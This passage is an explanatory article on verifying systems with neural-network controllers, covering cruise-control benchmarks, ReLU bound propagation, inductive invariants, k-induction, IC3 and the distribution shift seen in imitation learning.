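# Inductive invariants and reachable states in the verification of learned systems

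## What is being verified when a system contains a neural network?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a specification. Unlike testing, which checks only some inputs, it covers every input or behaviour in a stated class. Engineers have used it for decades on circuits, protocols and control software, and they now want it for systems in which a neural network makes some of the decisions. These systems are harder to verify because a network is a large numerical function whose parameters come from fitting data, which leaves no design argument to formalise, and because once the network's outputs act on the world, they affect its next inputs.

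### A cruise controller as a transition system

Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a set speed and slows it when the car ahead comes too close. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a version controlled by a neural network, one of the benchmarks in a yearly friendly competition between verification tools. Six numbers describe the traffic: the position, speed and acceleration of each car. The network receives five: the set speed, the desired time gap to the car ahead, its own car's speed, the distance between the cars and their relative speed. It outputs an acceleration command every 0.1 seconds.

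A *state* of this system is one assignment of values to the six numbers. A *transition system* consists of a set of states, a set of initial states, and a relation that specifies which states can follow each state. In the benchmark's initial states, the lead car has a position between 90 and 110 and a speed between 32 and 32.2, the controlled car has a position between 10 and 11 and a speed between 30 and 30.2, and both accelerations are zero. Each step runs the network on the current state and then applies the equations of motion for one control period. A *run* is a sequence of states that starts with an initial state and follows the relation at every step. A state is *reachable* if some run contains it.

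The network always gives the same command in the same state, but Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021) point out in *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* that its environment need not be deterministic. In the benchmark, the lead car brakes with a fixed command of −2. If its driver could do anything between full braking and full throttle, a single state would have infinitely many successors, and a proof would have to cover all of them.

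A *safety property* forbids certain states and holds if none of them is reachable. (Liveness properties, which require something good to happen eventually, usually call for a different kind of argument.) For the cruise controller, the forbidden states are those where the gap is smaller than 10 plus 1.4 times the car's own speed. The claim covers the 5 seconds, or 50 control periods, after the lead car starts to brake. Every initial state is safe, because the smallest initial gap is 79 and the largest required distance is about 52.3. The proof must show that all the states that follow are safe too. Without the 5-second limit there is no last step, and inductive invariants are used to handle this case. An inductive invariant is a property that holds in every initial state, and any step from a state that satisfies it leads to another that does.

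### The network alone and the closed loop

A claim about the network alone has the form "every input in this set gives an output in that set." For example, whenever the gap is below 20 and the lead car is slower, the command is negative. This describes only the function the network computes, not how the cars move over time. The safe-distance claim is about the *closed loop*, which is the controller and its environment together, with each one's output serving as the other's input. A network can satisfy the braking claim and still crash the car, because a negative command may be too weak or come too late.

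A claim about a closed-loop system is always relative to a set of initial states and a model of the environment. *NNV* (2020), which describes a verification tool of that name, includes a case study of a cruise controller with 5 layers of 20 units. When the lead car started at a speed between 24 and 25, the computed gap fell below the safe distance in some control steps, so the system counted as unsafe. It was not found unsafe when the starting speed was between 29 and 30. The network was the same in both cases, so no property of the network alone can explain the different results. The controller had also been trained on a linear model of the car, and it was markedly less safe on a nonlinear one. A proof that uses a wrong model of the car does not guarantee anything about the real car.

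Claims about the network alone can help verify the loop if someone works out what the loop requires of each decision. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) gives such a condition for cruise control. Let p be the gap, v the relative speed (negative when the cars are closing), T the time between decisions and B the strongest braking. The controller may hold the relative speed constant for one period only if 2B(p + Tv) > v². Here p + Tv is the gap left after the period and v²/(2B) is the distance needed for an emergency stop, so the inequality holds only if there is room to stop. The paper sets B = 100 and T = 0.1. With a gap of 10 and a closing speed of 30, the remaining gap is 7 and the stop takes 4.5, so the controller may hold the relative speed. At a closing speed of 40, the remaining gap is 6 and the stop takes 8, so the controller has to brake.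 Checking whether a given network satisfies this condition involves only the function it computes and a set of inputs.

Existing tools mostly answer questions of that sort. Zhou and Tripakis (2023) write in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* that network verifiers typically cannot handle the environment's part of the transition relation. One can chain copies of the network, one per decision, but Amir and colleagues compare this to reasoning about a significantly larger network. The cruise controller has 100 hidden units, so chaining its 50 decisions produces 5,000, not counting the encoding of the physics between decisions. Reachability tools instead propagate a whole set of states through the controller and environment together.

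### ReLU networks and what a verifier does with them

Most of this work concerns networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU computes max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's values by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of biases and applies the ReLU to every entry. In a toy network of Amir and colleagues, the input (1, 3) gives weighted sums of 18 and −3, which the ReLUs turn into 18 and 0, and the output is 54.

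Each unit is therefore either active or inactive. On the region of inputs that produces a given pattern of active units, the network is affine (linear plus a constant). There are 2¹⁰⁰ ways, about 10³⁰, to label 100 units active or inactive, but only a small share of these patterns can occur with five inputs. The calculation that turns the cruise controller's state into those five inputs is also affine. *Closing the Loop* (2026) adds it to the network as a fixed first layer, which makes the whole map from state to command a single ReLU network.

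A network verifier takes a network N, a precondition P on the input and a postcondition Q on the output. By convention Q describes the *bad* outputs, so the tool looks for an input x for which P(x) and Q(N(x)) are both true. If it shows that there is none, no input that satisfies P produces a bad output. If it finds one, x is a counterexample, and anyone can confirm it by running the network. Otherwise the tool stops without an answer, because time ran out or its bounds were too loose. For the toy network just mentioned, the input (0, −1) gives 0, so it is a counterexample to the claim that the output always exceeds 5.

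A verifier is *sound* if it never declares a false property proved. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it answers every query it accepts with a proof or a counterexample. Users can do without completeness, because an answer of "unknown" does not mislead them, but an unsound verifier gives them little more assurance than a test suite.

### Bound propagation, worked through

*Bound propagation* computes guaranteed output bounds by passing the input's bounds through the network layer by layer. Take a network with one input and two hidden units:

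N(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), for x in [0, 2].

Up to x = 1, the second unit is inactive and N(x) = x. Above x = 1, both units are active and N(x) = x − (x − 1) = 1. So the true range is [0, 1].

The simplest version of the method computes an interval for each unit separately. ReLU(x) lies in [0, 2]. The quantity x − 1 lies in [−1, 1], so ReLU(x − 1) lies in [0, 1]. The smallest difference these intervals permit is 0 − 1 and the largest is 2 − 0, which gives [−1, 2]. This is an *over-approximation*, a set that contains every true value and possibly others. It is too wide because the method ignores that both units receive the same x. The first unit can reach 2 only when the second is at 1, so the difference can never be 2.

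With these bounds a verifier can prove that N(x) ≤ 3 but not that N(x) ≤ 1.5, although both are true. Splitting the input tightens the bounds. On [0, 1] the second unit is zero and the output bounds are [0, 1]. On [1, 2] the units lie in [1, 2] and [0, 1], so their difference lies in [0, 2]. The union of the two output intervals is [0, 2], and the lower bound is now exact. Halving [1, 2] gives [0.5, 1.5] on each half and [0, 1.5] overall, which proves that N(x) ≤ 1.5. In general, splitting [1, 2] into n equal pieces gives an upper bound of 1 + 1/n. This is greater than 1 for every n, so no finite number of input splits proves N(x) ≤ 1 with intervals alone.

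Splitting into cases by whether each unit is active does prove the property. When both units are active, x − (x − 1) simplifies to 1 before any interval bounds are applied. This case analysis, with exact linear arithmetic in each case, makes a procedure complete.

One can also propagate linear bounds instead of intervals. On [0, 2] the first unit is always active and equals x. The second lies below the line x/2 and above the line α(x − 1), for any slope α between 0 and 1. So N(x) ≥ x − x/2 ≥ 0 and N(x) ≤ x − α(x − 1), which equals 1 when α = 1. These bounds give the true range, [0, 1], without any splitting. The choice of slope matters, because with α = 0 the upper bound would be 2. The verifier α,β-CROWN optimises its bounds by gradient ascent before splitting, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP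 2026)*.

### The price of exactness, and the tools

Larger networks are rarely this simple to verify. Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so every known algorithm needs exponential time in the worst case. One set of queries in the 2026 competition shows why. Each query starts from a 3-SAT formula, a list of clauses that each join three true-or-false variables or their negations with "or". A solution is an assignment of values that makes every clause true. A formula with v variables and c clauses becomes a network with c + 2v hidden units. Two units per variable detect values other than 0 and 1, because on [0, 1] ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) is zero only at the two ends. One unit per clause detects a clause with no true member. A counterexample then exists exactly when the formula has a solution, so a verifier that was fast on every network could solve every 3-SAT formula quickly.

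Marabou and α,β-CROWN, two of the established tools, read networks in ONNX, a common exchange format for trained models, and claims in VNN-LIB, a language for conditions on inputs and outputs. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes a sound and complete search that splits units into an active and an inactive case and repeats bound propagation in every new case, which often fixes other units as active or inactive without a split. Marabou can also write out a certificate for a claim it has proved, which a separate checker can check. α,β-CROWN combines splitting with linear bound propagation, which it runs on graphics processors. On the 3,373 queries of the competition's regular track, it proved 1,982 claims and found 1,182 counterexamples, leaving 209 queries without an accepted answer.

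The effect of splitting is clear in the results for 186 of those queries, which concern 45 small networks that issue turn advisories to aircraft. α,β-CROWN settled all of them, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry built on the same bound-propagation library but without splitting, got 54 proofs and 38 counterexamples. It left the rest unanswered, which is not the same as answering them incorrectly. SobolBox, however, can give incorrect answers. It samples the network, refines the extremes it finds, and declares a claim proved if the resulting range contains no violation. This range can be too narrow, so the method is unsound. On 21 queries about image generators, Ladner and colleagues counted two of its results as incorrect.

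Even a sound method usually has a numerical caveat. Many verifiers model the network with real numbers, but the network in use computes in floating point, so a claim with a tiny margin can hold for only one of these two versions.

### Test accuracy and verified sets

The *training distribution* is the probability distribution from which the training inputs came. Developers normally hold back part of the same data as a test set, and the network's accuracy on it estimates how often the network is right on new inputs from that distribution. Accuracy changes when the distribution changes. One classifier in the competition, trained on German traffic signs, scores 96.45% on German test images, 88.17% on Belgian ones and 81.50% on Chinese ones, even though its developers removed the foreign sign classes that have no German counterpart.

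A verified claim involves no probabilities and covers every point in a set, even points that never occur in practice, but nothing outside the set. A cruise controller with 99.9% accuracy could still accelerate into the car ahead on a few inputs, whereas a safety proof over a region rules out such inputs within that region. But a proof for closing speeds up to 20 does not cover 25, even if that speed is common on the road.

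Certified accuracy combines the two. It is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that changing each pixel by at most ε cannot alter the answer. For one classifier of small colour photographs, with ε at 2/255 of the pixel range, Ladner and colleagues report a standard accuracy of 83.54% and a certified accuracy of 66.04%. The verifier reached its 1,000-second limit on 6.58% of the images. Each proof covers every permitted change to a test image, but the percentage still depends on where the test images came from.

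Someone also has to choose the set of inputs to check. Nobody knows how to write down "all pictures of a stop sign" as a condition on pixel values, so verification of image classifiers mostly covers small boxes around individual photographs. Amir and colleagues chose controllers for computer networks as test cases partly because their inputs are few and meaningful. The same is true of a cruise controller, so an engineer can write down a region that covers every gap and speed of interest, including combinations absent from the training data.

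## How can a property hold in every reachable state and not be inductive?

The inductive invariant method proves a safety claim with no time limit by checking a single step from every state in a suitably chosen set. This set usually includes states the system never reaches, so a safety property that holds in every reachable state can still fail the check because of a step from an unreachable one.

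### The three conditions

Let Init describe the initial states, Next the transition relation, and Safe the property to prove. The method needs another property, Inv, that meets three conditions:

1. Init ⇒ Inv: every initial state satisfies Inv.
2. Inv ∧ Next ⇒ Inv′: if a state satisfies Inv, so does every state that can follow it. (The prime means "in the next state".)
3. Inv ⇒ Safe: every state that satisfies Inv is safe.

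These three conditions guarantee that the system always stays safe. In a run s₀, s₁, s₂, … of any length, s₀ satisfies Inv by condition 1. If a state sᵢ satisfies Inv, the next state does too, by condition 2. So every state in the run satisfies Inv and is therefore safe by condition 3.

All three conditions are necessary. A property that every state satisfies meets the first two, but it doesn't rule out any unsafe states. A property that no state satisfies meets the last two, because there are no states to check, but it excludes the initial states.

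None of the conditions involves runs or reachability. This suits automated solvers, because a query about condition 2 involves only a current state and a next state, however long the system runs. It also means the method requires more than Safe being true in every reachable state. One can always try Safe itself as Inv, which makes condition 3 trivial. However, Surfing Complexity's *inductive invariants* (2018), a blog post about the specification language TLA+, points out that the correctness properties engineers want to check are usually not inductive.

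### From flowcharts to concurrent programs

*Assigning Meanings to Programs* (Floyd, 1967) attaches a proposition to every edge of a program's flowchart. For each command, the programmer must prove that if control enters by an edge whose proposition is true, it leaves by an edge whose proposition is true. Induction on the number of commands executed then shows that every proposition holds whenever control passes its edge. Floyd traced this idea to Perlis and Gorn. He also defined a counterexample to a single command as values that make the proposition true on entry and false on exit, whether or not the program ever produces those values.

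Two years later, Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* applied the approach to program text and gave a rule for loops. If an assertion P holds before the loop, and each run of the body that starts with P and the loop's condition true leaves P true, then P holds after any number of iterations. Hoare's example divides x by y through repeated subtraction. The remainder r starts at x and the quotient q at 0, and as long as y ≤ r, the program subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. The assertion is x = r + yq. It holds at the start, and the body preserves it because (r − y) + y(q + 1) = r + yq. For 17 divided by 5, the pair (r, q) goes through (17, 0), (12, 1), (7, 2) and (2, 3), and r + 5q is 17 each time.

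In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (1977) extended Floyd's method to concurrent programs, which have too many possible orders of execution to test exhaustively. He called a state legitimate if every process is at a point in its code whose assertion is true, then proved that the initial state is legitimate (condition 1) and that every step from a legitimate state leads to another (condition 2). In one example, a producer adds messages to a buffer that holds at most b, and a consumer removes them. The property to prove, that the number of messages stays between 0 and b, isn't inductive. If the buffer is full and the producer has already passed its test for free space, the state satisfies the bound, but the producer's next step overfills the buffer. The program never reaches such a state, but to exclude it Lamport needed assertions that relate the number of messages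 to the program's two counters and to each process's position in its code.

Pnueli (1977) treated invariance, meaning that a property holds throughout execution, as a general notion that covers partial correctness, mutual exclusion and freedom from deadlock. Manna and Pnueli (1984), in *Adequate Proof Principles for Invariance and Liveness Properties of Concurrent Programs*, then turned the two conditions into a proof rule. Only steps from *accessible* (that is, reachable) states need to preserve the property, but the check they recommend covers steps from all states, which they note is "a stronger statement". To make the check easier to satisfy, they added a rule that lets a proof assume invariants it has already established. Their proof that two processes never enter their critical sections together, for one short algorithm, uses ten auxiliary invariants, two of which they prove jointly.

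### A counter that never reaches 5

Zhou and Tripakis's first example, a modulo-4 counter, shows the same gap in a much smaller system. Its state is one integer s, which may be negative. The counter starts at 0, goes from 3 back to 0, and goes from any other value s to s + 1. Its only run therefore repeats 0, 1, 2, 3, and these are the only reachable states.

The safety property s ≠ 5 holds in every reachable state but is not inductive. Condition 1 holds because 0 ≠ 5. Condition 2, which requires that no state other than 5 steps to 5, fails at state 4. Since 4 is not 3, the counter adds 1 and reaches 5.

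The state 4 is a *counterexample to induction* because it satisfies the candidate property, s ≠ 5, but has 5 as a successor. It is not a counterexample to the safety claim, because no run contains it. The property is too weak to serve as an induction hypothesis because it does not exclude 4.

*Strengthening* fixes this by replacing the property with a narrower one that implies it and is inductive. Here 0 ≤ s ≤ 3 works. The initial value 0 is in the range, and every step stays in the range, because the counter moves from 0, 1 or 2 to 1, 2 or 3, and from 3 to 0. The range also excludes 5, so the new property implies the original one. In proofs by induction, a stronger claim is often easier to prove because it also gives a stronger hypothesis to reason from.

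Other strengthenings also work. The property s ≤ 3 is inductive without any lower bound, because every value below 3 rises by 1 and 3 falls to 0. The property "s is neither 4 nor 5" is also inductive. Only 4 steps to 5, and no state steps to 4, because 3 goes to 0.

### Assuming the property for several steps

The fact that nothing precedes 4 suggests a second remedy, which leaves the property alone and uses more of the past. *k-induction* assumes the property in k consecutive states before proving it for the next. Gadelha, Monteiro and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond k-induction*, credit its first version to Sheeran and colleagues. For a property P, it has two parts:

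- Base case: P holds in the first k states of every run.
- Step: whenever k consecutive states all satisfy P, every state that can follow the last of them satisfies P.

With k = 1, k-induction is ordinary induction. With k = 2, it proves s ≠ 5. The base case holds because the first two states are 0 and 1. For the step, suppose two consecutive states are followed by 5. The second must be 4, so the first must lead to 4. No state leads to 4, so this can't happen, and the property is 2-inductive.

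The base case has to cover the first k states of a run, not just the initial one. If the counter started at 4 instead of 0, the initial state would satisfy s ≠ 5, and the step for k = 2 would still succeed because it doesn't depend on where the counter starts. But the second state would be 5, and checking only the initial state would not reveal this violation.

k-induction is strengthening in another form. If P is k-inductive, then the property "P holds now and will hold for the next k − 1 steps, whatever happens" is inductive in the ordinary sense. For s ≠ 5 and k = 2, that property says that s is not 5 and its successor is not 5, which excludes exactly 4 and 5. The user doesn't have to invent the stronger property, but the solver has to reason about k copies of the transition relation, which gets expensive when each copy contains a neural network.

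Increasing k doesn't always help. The property s ≠ −1 is also true in every reachable state, but it is not k-inductive for any k. The states from −(k + 1) up to −2 are k consecutive states that all satisfy the property, and −2 steps to −1. For k = 2, the counterexample is −3, −2, −1. Ordinary strengthening proves the property, since s ≥ 0 is inductive and implies it.

Gadelha and colleagues give a software example with the same outcome. A program loops forever, reading an input on each pass, and reports an error if the input is 5 and a variable s is greater than 5. In actual runs, s starts at 1 and never exceeds 5, so the program is safe. But the induction step can start with s = 6. Inputs from 1 to 4 then leave s unchanged for as many passes as k requires, and an input of 5 triggers the error. Their basic algorithm raises k up to a set limit and then returns "unknown".

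One standard refinement requires the k states to be distinct. This misses no violations, because the shortest run to a violation never repeats a state. It rules out counterexamples that loop, and it makes k-induction complete for systems with finitely many states, because a path without repetition can't be longer than the number of states. The k required can still be enormous. The refinement doesn't help prove s ≠ −1, because the negative integers form an infinite chain with no repetition.

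### Why a strengthening always exists

Every true invariant has an inductive strengthening. If Safe holds in every reachable state, one such strengthening is membership in R, the set of all reachable states. It meets all three conditions because R contains the initial states, no step leaves R (any successor of a reachable state is reachable), and every state in R satisfies Safe.

R is also the strongest inductive invariant, meaning the smallest. Any other inductive invariant contains the initial states and is closed under steps, so it contains every reachable state by the argument at the start.

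There is also a largest one, the set of all states from which no sequence of steps, of any length, leads to a violation. No step leaves this set, because any state that can step outside it can also reach a violation. If the system is safe, the set also contains the initial states. For s ≠ 5, the largest set is every integer except 4 and 5. For s ≠ −1, it is every integer from 0 up. The smallest set is {0, 1, 2, 3} in both cases.

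Any usable invariant lies between these two extremes, though not every set between them is inductive. For example, verifying that a cruise controller is safe doesn't require its exact reachable states. A simpler region is enough if it contains those states, excludes the unsafe ones and has no step leading out of it.

### Why it can be hard to find

The existence proof doesn't show how to write the invariant down. The description "s is reachable" is correct but useless, because checking whether a state satisfies it is the original problem. A useful invariant needs a description that a solver can work with, such as a formula in linear arithmetic.

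Whether an inductive invariant can prove a property depends on the language in which the invariant is written. Suppose a system has two integers that start at x = 0 and y = 0, and each step adds 2x + 1 to y and then 1 to x. The run is (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 4), (3, 9), and so on, so y is always the square of x, and y ≠ 2 holds in every reachable state. The formula y = x² is inductive and proves this, but no set of linear inequalities joined by "and" can. The inequalities would all have to hold at (0, 0) and (2, 4), and a linear inequality that holds at two points also holds at their midpoint, here (1, 2), where y = 2. If the language also allows "or", this invariant proves the property: (x = 0 and y = 0) or (x = 1 and y = 1) or (x ≥ 2 and y ≥ 4).

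Adding features to the language doesn't solve the problem in general. *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (Jacoby, Barrett and Katz, 2020) notes that automatically discovering an invariant that proves a given safety property is typically undecidable. The reason is that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it ever stops, which is known as the halting problem. A program can be treated as a transition system whose halted states are unsafe. That system is safe exactly when the program runs forever, which, by the argument above, is exactly when an inductive invariant exists. An algorithm that could always tell whether one exists would therefore solve the halting problem.

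The same reasoning shows that, for any language of formulas in which a machine can check the three conditions, there are safe systems whose invariants the language can't express. Suppose instead that every program that runs forever had an invariant in such a language. One could then run a program to see whether it halts while also checking every formula in turn. One of the two searches would always succeed, which would again solve the halting problem.

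This is a result about the worst case. With finitely many states the problem is decidable, although a system with 100 bits of memory has 2¹⁰⁰ states. People also regularly find invariants for infinite systems. Lamport's second example was the bakery algorithm, in which processes take numbered tickets to decide who goes next. One of his theorems cut one class of proof obligations from a possible 418 to 11, and he expected automatic provers to handle most of the rest. But designing the assertions took "considerable human ingenuity". Manna and Pnueli (1995), in *Invariance*, similarly call the search for a strengthening "the creative step".

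A common way to automate that step is to search only for invariants that fit a fixed template. In an example from Jacoby and colleagues, a recurrent network (a network that keeps a memory between inputs) adds each input, a number between −3 and 3, to a stored value and resets any negative total to zero. If the template is "the stored value is at most a constant times the number of inputs so far", the constant 3 works, because the value starts at zero and no input adds more than 3. Using a template makes the search manageable, but if the search fails, an invariant of another form may still exist.

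### Learning from counterexamples to induction: IC3

Another approach uses each failed check to improve the candidate. If state 4 breaks the proof of s ≠ 5, we can show that 4 is unreachable and add s ≠ 4 to the hypothesis. The IC3 algorithm, also known as property-directed reachability, does this systematically. Gadelha and colleagues attribute it to Bradley and colleagues and note that it scales on some benchmarks where k-induction fails.

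IC3 keeps a series of sets F₀, F₁, F₂ and so on. F₀ is the set of initial states. Each later Fᵢ is an over-approximation of the states reachable within i steps, contains the set before it, and includes no unsafe state. Every step from Fᵢ lands in Fᵢ₊₁. The algorithm starts by checking that no run violates the property within its first two states. It then works on the last set in the series, Fₖ, as follows:

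1. Look for a state c in Fₖ that steps to an unsafe state. This is a counterexample to induction.
2. Check whether any state in Fₖ₋₁ other than c steps to c. If none does and c is not initial, then c is unreachable within k steps.
3. In that case, enlarge c to a bigger set of states that the same argument excludes, and remove the whole set from F₁ up to Fₖ.
4. If some state does step to c, treat that state in the same way one level earlier. If the chain leads back to an initial state, it is a real violation of the property.
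5. When Fₖ has no such states left, add a new set Fₖ₊₁ that contains all safe states, and carry over every exclusion that still holds one step later.

The algorithm stops with a proof when two neighbouring sets are equal. Steps from Fᵢ land in Fᵢ₊₁, so if the two are the same set, no step leaves it. This set contains the initial states and no unsafe ones, so it is an inductive invariant.

If the counter stores s in three bits, s ranges from 0 to 7 and 7 rolls over to 0. To check s ≠ 5, IC3 starts with F₀ as {0} and F₁ as everything except 5. State 4 is in F₁ and steps to 5, but it is not reachable within one step, because the only state in F₀ is 0, which steps to 1. IC3 then tries to drop bits from the binary form of 4, which is 100, while the argument still holds. Dropping the last two leaves "the first bit is 1", which describes 4, 5, 6 and 7. The initial state isn't among them, and 0 doesn't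 step to any of them, so IC3 removes all four from F₁, leaving {0, 1, 2, 3}. No state in F₁ now leads to 5, so IC3 adds F₂. No step from F₁ sets the first bit to 1, so IC3 can exclude the same states from F₂. F₂ then equals F₁, and IC3 has found the invariant 0 ≤ s ≤ 3 from one counterexample to induction.

The enlargement in the third step is most important when the system is large or infinite. Removing only the state 4 would have been enough here, but a system with 2¹⁰⁰ states may have too many unreachable states to remove one at a time. On the original counter with unbounded integers, the first counterexample to induction for s ≠ −1 is −2. If the algorithm removes only −2, the next is −3, then −4, and it never finishes. It has to generalize from −2 to all negative numbers, and no method of generalizing like this succeeds on every system, for the reasons given above. With finitely many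 states, IC3 always stops eventually.

Like Manna and Pnueli's 1984 rule, IC3 uses facts it has already established to make the next one easier to prove. Unlike that rule, IC3 at first establishes its facts only for a limited number of steps.

### What a failed check shows

Three properties of the counter fail the induction check in the same way. For s ≠ 5, the state 4 steps to 5. For s ≠ −1, the state −2 steps to −1. For s ≠ 2, the state 1 steps to 2. The first two properties hold in every reachable state and the third does not, because a run can reach 1 but not 4 or −2. The check doesn't test whether a run can reach those states, so its failure doesn't distinguish the true properties from the false one.

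A counterexample to induction proves that the candidate is not inductive. It neither proves that the system is unsafe nor gives evidence that it is safe. If the candidate was a proposed strengthening, a different strengthening might still work.

Finding out whether the counterexample is reachable is, in general, as hard as the original question, but the counterexample can still guide a search for bugs. Gadelha and colleagues search forwards from the initial states and use each failed induction step as a partial route to an error. If the forward search reaches a state on that route, the two pieces form a real violation. They report that this method needs half as many iterations to find a bug as plain k-induction. Combined with automatically generated bounds on the program's variables, it gave more than twice as many correct proofs as 2LS, another verifier that uses k-induction, and about 35%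 more correct alarms.

An inductiveness check can also fail without finding a real counterexample to induction. The solver may run out of time, or it may use an over-approximation of the transition relation and return a pair of states where the second doesn't follow the first. The candidate may still be inductive, and a more precise check could prove it.

A genuine counterexample to induction has some practical use even when it is unreachable, because it shows what would happen if something outside the model put the system in that state. A hardware fault that set the unbounded counter to −2 would do little harm, since the counter would return to 0 in two steps. A fault that set it to 4 would make it go to 5 and keep increasing forever, because it resets only from 3.

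## Why does the difference matter more when a component was learned?

The counter follows an explicit rule, which is to add 1 unless the value is 3, so anyone can work out what it does in the unreachable state 4. If a trained network replaces the rule, the training data constrain its outputs only in the states they contain. Its outputs in other states depend on how the network happens to generalise. An inductive proof usually has to cover some of those other states, so it can succeed or fail because of behaviour that nobody specified.

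### Four sets of states

It helps to keep the reachable states apart from three other sets:

- The *covered* states are those in the training data or close to them.
- The *candidate* states are those that satisfy the candidate invariant.
- The set of *all inputs* contains every state the network accepts.

The system's safety depends only on the network's outputs in reachable states, but the success of an inductive proof depends on the network's outputs in every state that satisfies the candidate invariant, and some of these may be far from any training example. For the cruise controller, a candidate might require the gap to exceed the emergency stopping distance. With the braking limit of 100 used earlier, a gap of 9 at a closing speed of 40 meets this requirement, but recordings of careful drivers would rarely include such a state.

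Test accuracy is evidence only about the states that the test data cover. Dietterich (2025) notes in *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems* that the error can be arbitrarily large if the system operates mostly in a region that the training data cover poorly.

### Two networks that fit the same data

Zhou and Tripakis also describe a version of their counter with a network in the loop. The network reads s and outputs a number a. If a ≥ 0, the counter resets to 0, and otherwise it adds 1. Suppose the training data consist of four examples, with output −1 at 0, 1 and 2 and output 1 at 3. The safety property is now 0 ≤ s ≤ 10. Here are two networks that fit the data exactly:

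B(s) = −1 + 2·ReLU(s − 2) − 4·ReLU(s − 3) + 2·ReLU(s − 4)

A(s) = B(s) + 2·ReLU(s − 9)

A and B both output −1 when the counter is from 4 to 9, so both add 1 to it. At 10, the extra term in A equals 2, so A outputs 1 and the counter resets. B still outputs −1 at 10, so its counter goes to 11.

When started at 0, both systems repeat 0, 1, 2, 3 forever, so both are safe. With network A, the safety property is also inductive, because every step from a state between 0 and 10 stays in that range. With network B, it is not inductive, and the counterexample to induction is state 10, which B takes to 11. If a fault puts the counter at 7, both networks count up to 10. A then returns the counter to 0, while B moves it to 11 and keeps increasing it.

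In this example the inductiveness check depends only on the output at 10. From 0 to 9 both possible actions keep the counter in the range, so a network that got all four training examples wrong would still pass if it reset at 10. If it wrongly added 1 at 3, the counter would cycle through 0 to 10 and remain safe. The same mistake in network B would take the counter from 0 to 11 in eleven steps.

The narrower invariant 0 ≤ s ≤ 3 still proves that B is safe. Zhou and Tripakis do not specify the network's output outside that range, but the range is inductive whatever that output is. For B, this is the only inductive invariant that implies the safety property, because every state from 4 to 10 leads to 11. A has eight such invariants: the range 0 to 3 alone, or together with all the states from k to 10, for any k from 4 to 10. B's only invariant is easy to find when there are four reachable states.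 For a cruise controller that behaved like B, a proof would need an almost exact description of the reachable states.

Testing on more data from 0 to 3 can't distinguish the two networks. Dietterich proposes a check that bounds how far a network departs from a straight line between neighbouring training examples, but it can't distinguish them either. Both networks equal −1 up to 2 and then rise in a straight line to 1 at 3, so the departure is zero. The check covers the space between examples, and 10 lies beyond the last one.

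### When an unreachable counterexample matters

Standard k-induction, as Gadelha and colleagues describe it, treats every counterexample from its induction step as spurious and discards it. When a component was learned, discarding these counterexamples can lose useful information about how the network behaves where it had no training data. The system could still enter such a state through a hardware fault, a sensor error, an initial state that the model left out, or a retrained network that makes a new mistake. An engineer who sees the counterexample at 10 can add a training example there, or a fixed rule that resets the counter.

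Some counterexamples do not justify changing the network. A candidate invariant for the cruise controller may include states in which the lead car reverses at motorway speed, and making the network behave well in those states would gain little. It makes more sense to narrow the candidate to exclude them.

### How a policy's own errors take it away from its data

In the counter, the covered and reachable states were the same. They often differ when a network learns by copying an expert. *Imitation learning* trains a policy (a rule that maps states to actions) on an expert's demonstrations. Its simplest form, *behaviour cloning*, fits the expert's actions in the demonstrated states. The data therefore cover the states the expert reaches. A small mistake can take the policy to a state the expert never visited, where it has no examples and is more likely to make another mistake.

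Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the horizon T, the number of decisions in a run. Suppose each step costs between 0 and 1, and in the states the expert visits, the policy's action differs from the expert's with average probability ε. Then:

cost of the policy ≤ cost of the expert + T²ε

To see why, let εₜ be the error rate at step t. Until its first mistake, the policy acts exactly as the expert would, so the chance that the first mistake comes at step t is at most εₜ. After that mistake, each remaining step may add 1 to the loss, for a total of at most T. Summing over the steps bounds the expected extra loss by T(ε₁ + … + ε_T), which is T²ε.

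The quadratic growth can occur. Suppose a policy has to repeat its previous output, which is 0 or 1, and fails with probability 0.0001 at each step. During training the previous output is always correct, so 1,000 predictions contain 0.1 mistakes on average. In use, one slip makes every later output wrong until another slip corrects it. The expected number of mistakes in 1,000 steps is about 47, compared with the bound of 100.

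Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed an algorithm that collects data where the policy actually goes. They called it DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Run the policy and record the states it visits.
3. Ask the expert for the correct action in each of those states.
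4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, retrain, and return to step 2.

After enough rounds, at least one of the policies has an extra cost of at most uTε plus a constant, where T is the horizon. Here ε is the error rate that the best single policy achieves on the states visited during training, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over right after it. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u doesn't depend on T and the bound is linear in T. If a mistake is irrecoverable, u can be as large as T, and the bound is quadratic again.

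Ross and colleagues tested this on a kart-racing game with a track that floats in space. A human demonstrated the steering, and the policy was a linear function of the pixels of a small image. With behaviour cloning, more laps of data didn't improve the policy, because the human's laps were all similar and included no examples of recovering from an error. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off after 5 rounds of one lap each, and never after 15. In a second game, Super Mario Bros., the cloned policy often got stuck against an obstacle. The expert always jumped from further away, so the data had no examples of getting out of that position.

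DAgger brings the states covered by the training data closer to the reachable ones. It doesn't sample the other candidate states, so it could still produce a network like B. Its guarantee also covers only average cost, and a low average doesn't prove that the system never reaches an unsafe state. Another approach is to try to keep the system within the states its data cover, which requires a separate guarantee.

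### What later theory changed

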